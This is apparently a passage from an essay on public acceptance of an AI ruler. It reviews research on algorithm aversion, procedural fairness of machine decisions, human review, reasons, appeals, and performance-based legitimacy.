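By 2025, three groups of researchers had published meta-analyses, which convert the results of many studies to a common scale and pool them. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants. Li and colleagues pooled 287 results from 119,358 participants, and Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The three groups searched much the same literature and probably included many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

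The common scale is Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

*d* = (average for the AI − average for the human) / pooled standard deviation

Suppose people rate a human adviser 5.0 out of 7 on average and an AI adviser 4.7, with a standard deviation of 1.4 in both groups. Then *d* is −0.3/1.4, or about −0.21. A negative value means that people preferred the human. Zehnle and colleagues found an average *d* of −0.21.

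The number is easier to understand as the chance that a randomly drawn rating of an AI is higher than a randomly drawn rating of a human. If both sets of ratings follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the difference between the two draws (the AI's rating minus the human's) is also normal. In standard deviations of the original ratings, this difference has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two draws add up (1 + 1 = 2). The chance that the AI's rating is higher is therefore Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. Li and colleagues use the same formula. For *d* = −0.21, it gives Φ(−0.148), or about 44%.

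Li and colleagues found an average of −0.15, which comes to 46%, compared with the 50% expected if people had no preference. This average aversion is real but small, and many people must have rated the AI above the typical human.

The averages also hide a great deal of variation, so they are not enough to predict how people will react to a particular machine. Zehnle and colleagues' *Descriptive Statistics* gives an expected range of −1.20 to 0.78 for the effect in a new study of this kind. This means that if one rating of an AI and one of a human were drawn at random, the AI's might be higher anywhere from 20% to 71% of the time.

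Some of the variation depends on how well the machine performs. Zehnle and colleagues found an effect of −0.53 where the AI was worse than the human and −0.23 where the two were equally good. The second figure is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, since the human was no more accurate. Where the AI was better, the effect was −0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better performance thus seems to have removed most of the aversion without making people prefer the machine, although only 35 of the 440 results concerned an AI that outperformed the human.

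The preference also depends on who the human is. The average was −0.27 against a human expert and 0.01, or no preference, against a non-expert. This matters for rulers because voters disagree about whether politicians are experts. Someone who considers her member of parliament an amateur might have no preference between him and a machine, but prefer a good civil servant to both.

### Whether aversion has weakened

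Aversion seems to have declined. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.42 in studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in studies from 2020 onwards. In the later period, people's judgements of how competent or how good the AI was showed no aversion (0.02), but their feelings about it (−0.17) and their behaviour towards it (−0.19) were still negative.

Li and colleagues found that acceptance rose by 0.02 per year. Over a decade, that would add up to 0.2, about the size of the average aversion in the other meta-analysis. Nobody asked the same question every year, so the trend could partly reflect a change in what researchers chose to study. This is less likely because Li and colleagues allowed for many features of the AI, the task and the participants.

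The analysis by Zehnle and colleagues includes no publications after 2023, so it can't show whether the trend has continued, and most of its participants had probably never used a capable chatbot. Familiarity with chatbots since then may have reduced aversion further. But people may also have seen more machine mistakes, which would increase aversion if Dietvorst and colleagues are right.

Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it, because effects shrink as experiments become more realistic. If so, laboratory studies would overstate aversion outside the laboratory. But their comparisons of individual study features only weakly support this. Average aversion was slightly lower in studies that gave participants a real incentive and in those that recorded behaviour, but slightly higher in field settings, and none of these differences was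 statistically significant. Only 21 of the 440 results came from the field.

The effect of one design choice is clearer. Zehnle and colleagues found twice as much aversion to AI when each participant judged both a human and an AI (a within-subjects experiment) as when each judged only one of them (a between-subjects experiment), at −0.38 against −0.19. Qin and colleagues likewise found more appreciation of AI in between-subjects experiments, but Li and colleagues found no such difference. People may accept a machine more readily when they aren't comparing it with a human. If so, an AI ruler would face less aversion once people had stopped thinking of human government as an available alternative.

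The meta-analyses disagree on other points too. After controlling for other factors, Li and colleagues found that people accept AI less in what they do than in what they say, and that they accept it more when accuracy earns them extra rewards. Zehnle and colleagues found no significant effect of either. They also found that aversion was strongest towards robots (−0.83, from only 13 results), whereas Qin and colleagues found appreciation to be stronger for robots than for software. Given these disagreements, factors that only one group has found to matter deserve little weight.

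### Capability and attention to the individual

Qin and colleagues tried to explain the variation with what they call the capability–personalization framework. When people choose between a human and an AI, they are supposed to consider two things:

1. Whether the AI is more capable than humans at the task.
2. Whether the task calls for attention to the individual, meaning that a good decision has to take account of someone's particular circumstances.

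People prefer AI to a human only if they think that it is more capable and that the task doesn't require attention to the individual. Otherwise they prefer the human. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples. Forecasting a product's sales and estimating a painting's period meet both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer fails the second, because patients want someone to consider their individual case, even though AI may be as good as a doctor. Running an experiment with human participants is fairly impersonal, but it fails the first condition because AI hasn't been shown to do it well.

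To test this, the researchers sorted the experiments into 93 kinds of decision, and coders rated each kind for how capable AI seemed and how much personalization was needed. Where AI was seen as more capable than humans and personalization as unnecessary, the average effect size was 0.27, meaning that a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time. For all other decisions, the average was −0.50, which corresponds to about 36%.

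If people require an AI to be capable and the task to be impersonal, failing both conditions should be no worse than failing one. If each condition simply added to the AI's appeal, failing both should be worse. In an analysis that excluded eight outlying results, Qin and colleagues found effects of −0.43 for capable AI on personal tasks, −0.47 for less capable AI on impersonal tasks, and −0.36 where both conditions failed. These results fit the rule that people require both, since failing both was no worse than failing one.

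The framework also does better than the older distinction between objective and subjective tasks. Qin and colleagues had coders rate how much logical reasoning and emotion each decision involved, but no combination using these ratings identified the tasks on which people prefer AI. Zehnle and colleagues found little difference between objective tasks (−0.19) and subjective ones (−0.26). People can apparently accept a machine's judgement on an emotional matter, as long as the machine is good at the job and the decision isn't about their own particular case.

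The ratings of capability and personalization, however, came from coders, and the participants may have seen the tasks differently. Other differences between the tasks, such as how much is at stake, could also account for the pattern. Even where both conditions hold, Qin and colleagues expect 80% of new studies to have effects between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still show a mild preference for the human. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, said in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that they do not claim these are the only two dimensions that matter.

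### Four tasks of government

The framework gives predictions about government, although it comes mostly from research on consumers, patients and employees. The table applies it to four tasks. The middle columns contain guesses about what people would think, and the last column contains predictions rather than findings.

| Task | Would people think an AI more capable? | Does it call for attention to the individual? | Predicted preference |
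|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tax revenue | Probably | No | AI |
| Assigning tax audits | Probably | Not for most of the public, but perhaps for the person audited | AI for most, a human for some of those audited |
| Sentencing offenders | Doubtful | Yes | Human |
| Setting the law | People would disagree | Apparently not | AI, but only among those who think it more capable |

Forecasting tax revenue is the easy case for machine judgement because it closely resembles forecasting sales. Taxpayers don't expect the treasury's estimate of next year's receipts to reflect personal circumstances such as a divorce or a bad back.

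Machine audits could have broad support among the public but little among people who have been audited. MIT lists fraud detection among the tasks for which people tend to favour AI, and most citizens would probably see choosing whom to audit as a similar task. A builder whose income halved because he was ill might disagree, because he would want somebody to understand why his return looks odd. MIT Sloan describes the same split in hiring, where a recruiter may consider the screening of applications impersonal while the applicants may consider it very personal.

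Sentencing fails the second condition almost by definition, since a judge is supposed to weigh the offender's history and circumstances. Consistent with this, Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.45 for legal matters and public safety, about twice the overall average. This figure is based on only 28 results. Objections to machines making moral decisions may partly explain it.

Making laws is the most important task for an AI ruler. A tax rate or a speed limit applies to everyone alike, so setting one requires less attention to the individual than applying it. If that's right, the framework surprisingly implies that people who think an AI would make better laws should want it to make them. Yet most respondents in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey ruled out letting AI make laws, even on the assumption that it decides more accurately.

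The framework seems to leave out who has the final say, which matters a good deal in lawmaking. A defender could instead reply that lawmaking is personal, because people want lawmakers to understand their particular way of life, as farmers or as single parents. That may be true of some laws, but one could then call almost any task personal whenever people turned out to dislike a machine doing it, and the framework would no longer predict anything.

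### Who has the final say

Two of the meta-analyses suggest that people care how much autonomy an AI has even when the stakes are low. Li and colleagues found that, other things being equal, acceptance was about a third of a standard deviation lower for AI that acts with little or no human intervention than for AI that gives non-binding advice. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05, effectively no aversion, for AI with limited autonomy. This difference also helps explain the early conflict, since the participants who appreciated algorithms in 2019 were only taking advice.

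However, people seem content with very little control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing larger changes made relatively little difference.

Bohlen and colleagues tested the idea again with a new task, in which 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy and could choose to use a model whose predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average. Those who were allowed to shift each prediction by up to 50 bicycles were significantly more likely to choose the model than those who had to use its predictions unchanged or do without them. Wanting to adjust the predictions made some sense, since 67 of the 68 participants who beat the model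 had access to its predictions and so could correct them.

Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants charts of how the model reached its predictions. This raised the share who chose the model only modestly, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Li and colleagues found no clear benefit from letting users see how an AI works, although only seven of their results involved an AI whose workings users could see. If these results hold up, an AI whose decisions nobody could change would gain little acceptance by explaining them.

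An AI ruler is by definition hard to overrule, so this evidence suggests that people would be more averse to it than to a machine that advises. It might be able to reduce that aversion while keeping nearly all of its power, for example by setting the national budget and letting citizens vote to move each item by 2%. It is far from clear that this would work, because each participant in the experiments adjusted their own forecasts and nobody could outvote them. A citizen with one vote among 40 million might not feel that she had any control.

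## Whether people find decisions by a machine fair

In most experiments on algorithm aversion, participants could choose whether to use the algorithm. People who apply for a benefit or stand trial cannot choose how an authority decides their case, but they can still judge whether the decision is fair. A long line of psychological research suggests that this judgement affects whether people accept and obey an authority. An AI could therefore make good decisions and still lose support because of how it makes them.

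### Tyler's four elements

The best-known account comes from the American psychologist Tom Tyler, a co-author of one of the papers on taxpayers' beliefs discussed earlier. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler argued that people obey mainly because they think the authorities are legitimate, and much less because they fear punishment. He also argued that they judge legitimacy largely by procedural justice, meaning how fairly the authorities treat them and reach decisions. Four elements matter most:

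- A hearing: people can give their side before the authority decides.
- Respect: the authority is polite and takes their rights seriously.
- Neutrality: it applies the same rules to everyone and goes by the facts.
- Good motives: it seems to care about the people it deals with and to be trying to do right by them.

Suppose a police officer stops a driver for speeding. He listens to her explanation, stays polite, shows her the radar reading and mentions the school around the corner. She still has to pay the fine, but Tyler's theory predicts that she will accept it more readily, and keep to the limit more often afterwards, than a driver who got the same fine from a rude officer with a monthly quota to fill. In the terms introduced earlier, this fair treatment is mostly a source of throughput legitimacy, although a hearing also gives people a little input.

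People may care about procedure because fair procedures tend to produce accurate decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, cite research in which this explained part of the link between fair procedures and legitimacy. People may also care because the way an authority treats them shows where they stand in the group it represents, so a rude officer can make a driver feel like a second-class citizen. A sufficiently accurate machine should seem fair to people who mainly want accuracy, but it is much less clear that a machine can give people a sign of their standing, since courtesy from software may reveal nothing about what other people think of them.

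A machine can easily give people a hearing, at least in form. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used an AI that speaks and listens to conduct more than 90 interviews of about 45 minutes each in two days. No benefits office could afford the staff to give every claimant that much time. A machine can be polite just as easily, but respect may take more than politeness. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach mention the worry that people will not feel treated with dignity if a program handles their case as a mere data point.

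A machine has the best chance of doing better than an official on neutrality, because it has no relatives to favor. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues in which students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. They also describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had too few Black officers. In the second case, suspicion of the humans the machine would replace seems to have made people favor it, much as in the Federal Reserve experiment with AI. But people can also suspect an algorithm of discrimination, because it may have learned from biased past decisions.

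Good motives are the hardest element of fairness for a machine to supply. Most people presumably doubt that tax software wants anything, so they can only ask about the motives of whoever built or bought it. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) cites research by Ingrams and colleagues on the US tax authority, in which people thought AI was more competent but human decisions were more sincere and benevolent. A more capable AI could tell people that it cares about them, but they would have no easy way to check whether it does.

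### How large the fairness gap is

Researchers use the term "human–AI fairness gap" for the difference between how fair people rate human decisions and how fair they rate comparable machine decisions. The broadest evidence for it comes from hiring and other personnel decisions. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 365 results from 53 studies with 24,578 participants. Algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust, and with less interest in working for the organisation. The reactions depended partly on how much of the decision the algorithm made. These findings may not apply to government, because a job applicant who dislikes an employer's software can apply elsewhere, but a citizen doesn't have that option.

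Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 Americans from MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and described three public tasks to them: predicting where in a city violent crime will occur, admitting pupils to a school, and matching refugees with places where they are likely to find work. Each participant read about one of four procedures, which applied to all three tasks. In one, an official analysed the case and decided. In another, an algorithm did both and no human could override it. The other two combined human and machine. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning what it had decided in any particular case.

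The human procedure averaged 4.89 and the machine procedure 4.64. The gap of 0.25 is small. If ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.55, as the researchers assumed in their own calculations, it comes to 0.16 standard deviations, which is close to the average aversion in the meta-analyses discussed earlier. Both averages were also above the midpoint of 4, so participants on the whole considered even the machine procedure more fair than unfair. (They were mostly men, and mostly under 45, and people who earn money online may be unusually comfortable with computers.)

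Participants rated the machine lower even though they expected it to be about as accurate as the official, and the gap stayed the same when the researchers controlled for expected accuracy. This is evidence against the purely practical explanation of why people care about procedure, but the experiment doesn't show what participants objected to. They gave similar answers when asked whether they wanted a procedure for their own case and for the public, so they didn't simply dislike having a machine decide about them personally. Those answers also cast some doubt on the suggestion that people welcome algorithms mainly in decisions about others.

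These decisions all concerned individual cases, but an AI ruler would also make policy. The closest experiment to this was about the European Union's annual budget. Two of the three researchers in Lünich's team ran it in April 2019 with 572 members of a German volunteer panel. All participants read about how the EU divides its budget and saw the same pie chart of the result. One group read that politicians made the decision, a second that an AI made it alone using all available data, and a third that the AI suggested a budget that politicians then passed. Participants rated the decision on five-point scales.

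The AI that decided alone scored lower than the politicians on every measure. The difference was 0.49 for people's say in the decision (input), 0.35 for the fairness of the process (throughput), 0.22 for the chance of reaching the EU's goals and 0.35 for how far people accepted and agreed with the decision. The researchers had predicted that the AI would score higher than the politicians on the last two, which they treated as output legitimacy. Everyone saw the same pie chart, so participants must have rated the same budget lower when an AI had chosen it. Good results would have to outweigh that lower rating to win people over to an AI, although a budget is only a plan and people might judge actual roads and pensions differently.

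Even the politicians averaged only 1.90 out of 5 for input. Participants thought citizens had hardly any say in the EU's budget when politicians decided it, and even less if an AI did. The panel was well educated and interested in the topic, and its answers, from 2019, may be out of date.

### A human with the last word

Some remedies make decisions seem fairer whether a human or a machine makes them. These remedies narrow the gap in perceived fairness only if they improve people's view of machine decisions more than their view of human ones. Giving a human the final say works differently because it restores some of what people miss in a machine's decision.

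A small amount of human involvement can make an algorithmic procedure seem fairer. In one of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's mixed procedures, an official had the final say but only sometimes analysed a case himself, so decisions usually rested on the algorithm alone. Its average fairness rating was 4.84, statistically indistinguishable from the 4.89 for a purely human procedure. This closed about four fifths of the gap between the purely algorithmic and purely human procedures. In the other mixed procedure, the official always did his own analysis alongside the algorithm's. It averaged 5.20, higher than the official alone, partly because participants expected two analyses to be more accurate than one.

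*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The experiments compared how fair people found decisions by a human judge, an algorithm, and a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Human review eliminated the overall gap in perceived fairness between the human judge and the algorithm, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among some others.

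Officials seem to care about discretion more than the public does. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports an experiment on automated decisions in Finnish child protection, with 842 senior public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Human discretion and a transparent algorithm both made the decisions seem more legitimate, and both had larger effects on the administrators. Perhaps administrators know better how badly a rigid rule can fit a troubled family, or perhaps they simply value the discretion of people like themselves.

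Human approval does less for people's sense of having a say. In the EU experiment, the budget that an AI suggested and politicians passed matched the politicians' own budget on process and both measures of output, but scored 0.26 lower on input. This is understandable, because voters can remove the politicians who pass a budget but have no obvious way to influence the software that drafts it.

Lünich and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 1,205 Germans about sites for wind turbines in the summer of 2022. In one version, a citizens' council picked the areas and the regional authority approved them. In the other, an AI proposed the sites using data that included local feeling about turbines, and the authority again approved them. The AI version scored 0.23 lower on input, and the researchers found no difference in throughput or output. However, few real planning decisions involve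 a citizens' council, so the human version offered people far more say than they usually get. The researchers acknowledge that much of the difference may come from the council rather than the AI.

The researchers also tested whether an emergency would make people more tolerant of AI. Half the participants read a quotation from Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, who called energy a weapon in an economic conflict. Reading it made no detectable difference to how people rated either version. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people would accept government by machine in a crisis, because Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier and most participants were probably already thinking about the energy crisis.

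People seem to judge human approval of a machine's decisions by whether a human could step in, and much less by how often one does. This is awkward for anyone who regards a "human in the loop" as a safeguard, because an AI with real power might keep ministers and judges in their posts to sign its decisions. But participants in these experiments read that the human really did have the final say. If an AI ruler could ignore its ministers, their signatures would reassure people only until they noticed that it could. Such a system is closer to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's machine that no human can override, which had the lowest fairness rating of the four procedures.

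### Reasons

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether people find decisions fairer when they come with reasons. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population in age, gender and education. They read about an asylum seeker who asked to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate who applied for a master's in psychology. For each case they saw the authority's letter. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, while others saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

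The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, the mother received a refusal with one of the following:

- No reason.
- An empty reason: the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations.
- A general rule: places depend on the capacity of the daycare centres that parents choose.
- The rule and a counterfactual: she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.
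- The rule and a cause: the centres she chose have no bilingual places left.

Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows their estimates for all three cases combined, adjusted for participants' demographics. Each increase is relative to a letter that gave no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Increase for a human decision | Increase for an automated decision | Remaining gap |
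|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty reason | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Cause | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

Every type of reason raised the ratings of both humans and machines. Only the two that dealt with the person's own case clearly narrowed the gap between them, by about two thirds. The empty reason and the general rule changed the gap by amounts that could easily be due to chance.

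The effect on the gap varied by case. With a specific reason, a gap of less than 0.1 points remained for the university place, but about 0.3 points remained for the daycare place. Parents may want more from an authority that decides about their child than students want from an admissions office. For the asylum seeker, the remaining gap of about 0.2 points was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the gap had closed.

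The gap matters less when the automated decision is explained and the human one isn't. An automated decision with a specific reason scored over 0.6 points higher than a human decision with no reason. It also scored higher than a human decision with an empty reason, of the kind found in form letters from public offices. People used to officials who explain little would probably find a machine that explained each decision fairer, even if they would have preferred an official who did the same.

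These results qualify the earlier evidence that explanations do little to make people accept a machine. Unlike the charts in the bicycle experiment, Henning and Langenbach's letters told a person what had decided her case, which is probably closer to what most people want from an explanation. The results also fit the finding that people resist machines where they want attention to the individual. A specific reason, even one as simple as "The centres you chose are full", shows that the machine has taken the person's circumstances into account.

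Participants could not check the reasons they were given. Even the empty reason, which contained almost no information, made both kinds of decision seem fairer, so a specific but false reason would probably do at least as well, at least until somebody found out. A fluent AI could produce millions of such reasons. Fairness ratings can only show what satisfies people, so they can't answer the question philosophers ask, which is whether rulers owe people true reasons.

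### A hearing

Many people think that having your day in court means having a human hear your case. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this in two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Participants read about a refund for a damaged camera, bail before a trial and a sentence for manslaughter. According to the NCSC (2023), which supports American state courts, the claimant or defendant lost in all three cases. This made the test harder, because people have most reason to question a procedure after losing.

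In a study by Chen and colleagues, participants thought human judges were fairer than AI judges. Henning and Langenbach, summarizing the study, note that hearings can make automated decisions seem fairer too. Chen and colleagues conclude that human judges have no irreducible advantage in procedural fairness, because in some circumstances participants saw proceedings before an AI judge as no less fair than those before a human. This counts against the strongest version of the objection to AI judges, that only a person can give another person a hearing. However, participants were reading about someone else's hearing, and their own liberty was not at stake.

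In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, participants talked to a machine. The experiment was about losers' consent, political scientists' term for the losing side's willingness to accept a collective decision. Democracies depend on this consent, and an AI ruler would also need it for people to obey willingly, since any tax or budget disappoints somebody.

The researchers recruited 181 Americans online to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had first given the AI interviewer a long account of their lives and views. About half, including some of the same people, explored a display that arranged other participants by how much they supported each proposal and played clips from their interviews. Everyone then learned that the vote had gone against them. The researchers had arranged this result in advance so that they could study only people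 who lost.

Hearing from other people through the display increased trust in the decision more than giving an interview did. Among participants who had not given an interview, those who saw the display trusted the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and understood it better (by 0.77). They also seemed more willing to abide by it (by 0.34), though that result is less certain. The interview alone made people feel more heard (by 0.51 standard deviations) but did not significantly increase their trust in the decision or their willingness to abide by it.

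Among people who had given an interview, seeing the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and so took defeat harder. If that is right, an authority that asks people at length for their views and then decides against them may gain less than Tyler's theory predicts. Each of the four groups had fewer than 50 people, so the finding needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

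The experiment tests AI only as a listener. Participants saw each outcome as a majority vote, so they were deciding whether to accept a decision by other people. They might have reacted very differently to an AI that interviewed them for 45 minutes and then overruled them.

The votes were simulated, and the researchers chose which people appeared in the display so that the crowd seemed to agree with the result. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd mostly against it, while opponents saw a crowd mostly in favor. The display still raised trust. Selecting the crowd this way was legitimate in an experiment, but a government that controlled such a tool could use it to make almost any decision look like the will of the people.

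### Appeal

Even a well-explained decision can be wrong, and people usually want some way to challenge it. To study how people react when they learn they may not have one, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of tax administration, welfare approval and risk assessment for bail. In the first version, humans did the work, and in the second, AI did it and brought practical benefits. The other versions described the same benefits but warned that people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, that the government might come to depend on the AI and lose its own expertise, or that nobody could properly see how the AI worked.

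Participants then rated statements such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". On a seven-point scale, their sense of lost control averaged 4.14 when humans did the work and about 4.50 when AI did it and brought benefits. It rose to 5.36 when people also read that they might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, an increase more than twice as large as the one from humans to AI with benefits.

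The experiment doesn't show that a right of appeal would remove most of people's unease about machines, because no participant read about human officials whose decisions nobody could challenge. People might have found such officials just as alarming, in which case a right of appeal would make both kinds of authority more acceptable without narrowing the gap between them. The other two warnings also had almost the same effect (5.43 each), so participants may have been reacting to bad news about AI in general rather than to the loss of appeals.

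When people read only about the benefits, without a warning, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, even though they also felt less in control. With any of the warnings, trust fell below its level under human administration, and about two thirds or more of participants wanted the state to use less AI. An AI that performs well could therefore gain support that depends on people not thinking much about whether they can still take its power back.

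The warning about dependence describes a mild form of what would be permanent under an AI ruler. Such a ruler could let citizens appeal against individual decisions, but they could not appeal against being ruled by it. It could let a second system review every tax bill, give specific reasons for the result and correct mistakes faster than any court does now. A citizen might win her appeal over a daycare place or a fine, and many people might think that fair.

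## Whether good results earn a ruler legitimacy

A government can give people a polite hearing, specific reasons and a right of appeal while leaving them poor and unsafe. People presumably care about more than procedure, and many political scientists think a ruler comes to seem legitimate by providing security and prosperity. If so, this is probably the best way for an AI ruler to gain legitimacy, since it would have no dynasty or election behind it but might be very good at running a country.

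### Lipset's argument

The best-known version of this idea comes from the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, whose *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959) distinguished effectiveness from legitimacy and held that a country can have either without the other. Effectiveness is how well a political system does what people expect of a government, including people in groups that could threaten it, such as the army. Legitimacy is the system's ability to maintain the belief that its institutions are the right ones for the society.

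Lipset thought legitimacy mattered most when a government performed badly, because it could keep the system going through years of poor results. In the 1930s governments across the West failed to cope with the Depression. Democracy survived in countries like Britain and the United States, where most people believed in their institutions, but it collapsed in Germany, Austria and Spain, where that belief was much weaker.

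Lipset also argued that effectiveness can create legitimacy if it lasts for a number of generations, and he took effectiveness in the modern world to mean mainly steady economic growth. On his account, an AI that had governed well for ten years would have built up very little legitimacy, so it would be vulnerable in its first serious crisis.

It is also unclear how much good results would themselves contribute to a ruler's legitimacy. After several generations, no one alive would remember the old system, and people may accept the new one simply because it has always been there, which is close to what Weber called traditional authority. In that case, good results would matter mostly because they kept the ruler in place long enough for people to accept it out of habit.

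### What the Chinese surveys show

China is the usual test case for performance legitimacy, because the Communist Party allows no competitive national elections and has presided over decades of rapid growth. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) draws on eight rounds of interviews with more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. The share satisfied with the central government rose from 86% to 93% over that period. People in poorer inland regions were more likely than others to report growing satisfaction, which suggests that material improvement contributed to the rise.

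However, people can be satisfied with a government without believing that it has a right to rule. Growth also coincided with censorship and patriotic education, and their effects are hard to separate in the surveys. Respondents may also hide what they think of a government that could punish them.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* with list experiments, which estimate how many people support the Party without anyone revealing their own opinion. One random group might see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. A second group does the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as that they support the Party. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% of the second group must have agreed with the sensitive statement.

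When the researchers asked directly, over 90% of people said they supported the Party. In the list experiments, support was between 50% and 70%. Carter and colleagues consider this an upper bound, since some people may not trust even a list to hide their answers. On these figures, at least 20 points of the support people stated directly came from caution, although careless answers can also distort a list experiment. Support of 50% or more would still be impressive for a government that never faces an election. The Chinese evidence is therefore weaker than the direct answers suggest, but it doesn't refute the idea of performance legitimacy.

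People who answer polls about AI government today have no reason to fear that an AI will punish them for their answers. Under an AI ruler they might, especially if it could read their messages, and high approval would then be very weak evidence of real support.

### Public services in fragile states

Aid agencies have often assumed that a weak state can build legitimacy by providing clinics, schools and clean water. Claire Mcloughlin concluded in *When Does Service Delivery Improve the Legitimacy of a Fragile or Conflict-Affected State?* (2015) that this assumption lacked solid evidence. Whether a service improves legitimacy depends on what people expect the state to provide, whether they think it distributes the service fairly, how it treats them in the process, and whether they can tell that the state deserves the credit.

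Providing a service can even damage legitimacy. Mcloughlin has also written about Sri Lanka, where the government began requiring higher marks from Tamil university applicants than from Sinhalese ones in the early 1970s. The state was still educating thousands of students, but many young Tamils took the new rule as evidence that the state did not belong to them.

The Secure Livelihoods Research Consortium, a research programme funded mainly by the British government, interviewed people in several countries affected by conflict, including Nepal, Uganda and Pakistan, and interviewed the same people again about three years later. Better access to services was not consistently associated with a better opinion of the government. People who had problems with a service tended to think worse of the government, while those who had been able to attend a consultation or make a complaint tended to think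 better of it.

These findings make performance hard to separate from procedure. Providing a clinic is a matter of performance, but people seem to judge the state partly by how it runs the clinic. An AI that provided excellent services might therefore gain little legitimacy from them if people thought it ignored complaints or favoured another region.

Reminding people what their government provides doesn't reliably help either. *Outcomes or participation* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023) reviews field experiments in which tax authorities told taxpayers what their money paid for. The messages did not increase payments in Minnesota, Argentina, Switzerland or Israel. They did have an effect on Norwegians who probably had foreign income, and a small effect (1.3%) on people in the United Kingdom who were late with their tax returns. But most taxpayers already know that taxes pay for roads and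 hospitals, so a letter is a much weaker test than a new hospital would be.

### Results against procedure

Well-run countries often have both good results and good procedures, which makes it hard to tell from real countries which of the two people care about more. Experimenters can vary them separately. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high school students, and another with a random sample of adults.

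Some participants read about a decision that would affect them, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. In other experiments, the researchers gave school classes about $290 on average to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The researchers varied how the decision was made, for instance by direct vote, elected representatives or experts. They asked participants how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

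Getting the outcome they wanted raised people's acceptance of a decision about twice as much as a better procedure did, even when that procedure was a direct vote, which is probably the most a government can offer. Whether experts or elected representatives made the decision rarely mattered. This suggests that people might accept an AI ruler, since it would resemble a panel of unelected experts, but these experts were human and worked for an ordinary democratic government.

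The result seems to contradict Tyler's research on procedural justice, but Esaiasson and colleagues agree with Tyler that people who think a procedure is fair are more willing to accept its decisions. The trouble is that people also think a procedure is fairer when they win. The total effects on acceptance are:

effect of the procedure = *A* × *B*

effect of the outcome = *D* + (*C* × *B*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better procedure and a favourable outcome each raise perceived fairness by 0.2 points, and that each point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.5 points. Suppose also that a favourable outcome directly raises acceptance by another 0.1. A better procedure then raises acceptance by 0.1 (0.2 × 0.5), and a favourable outcome raises it by 0.2 (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1). Perceived fairness has a large effect in this example, but a government still gains only half as much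 acceptance by improving its actual procedures as by giving people what they want.

The result was even starker in the experiment with adults, in which 1,001 Swedes considered a local ban on begging. The outcome had a large effect on acceptance, but using a referendum instead of a council decision had no statistically significant effect.

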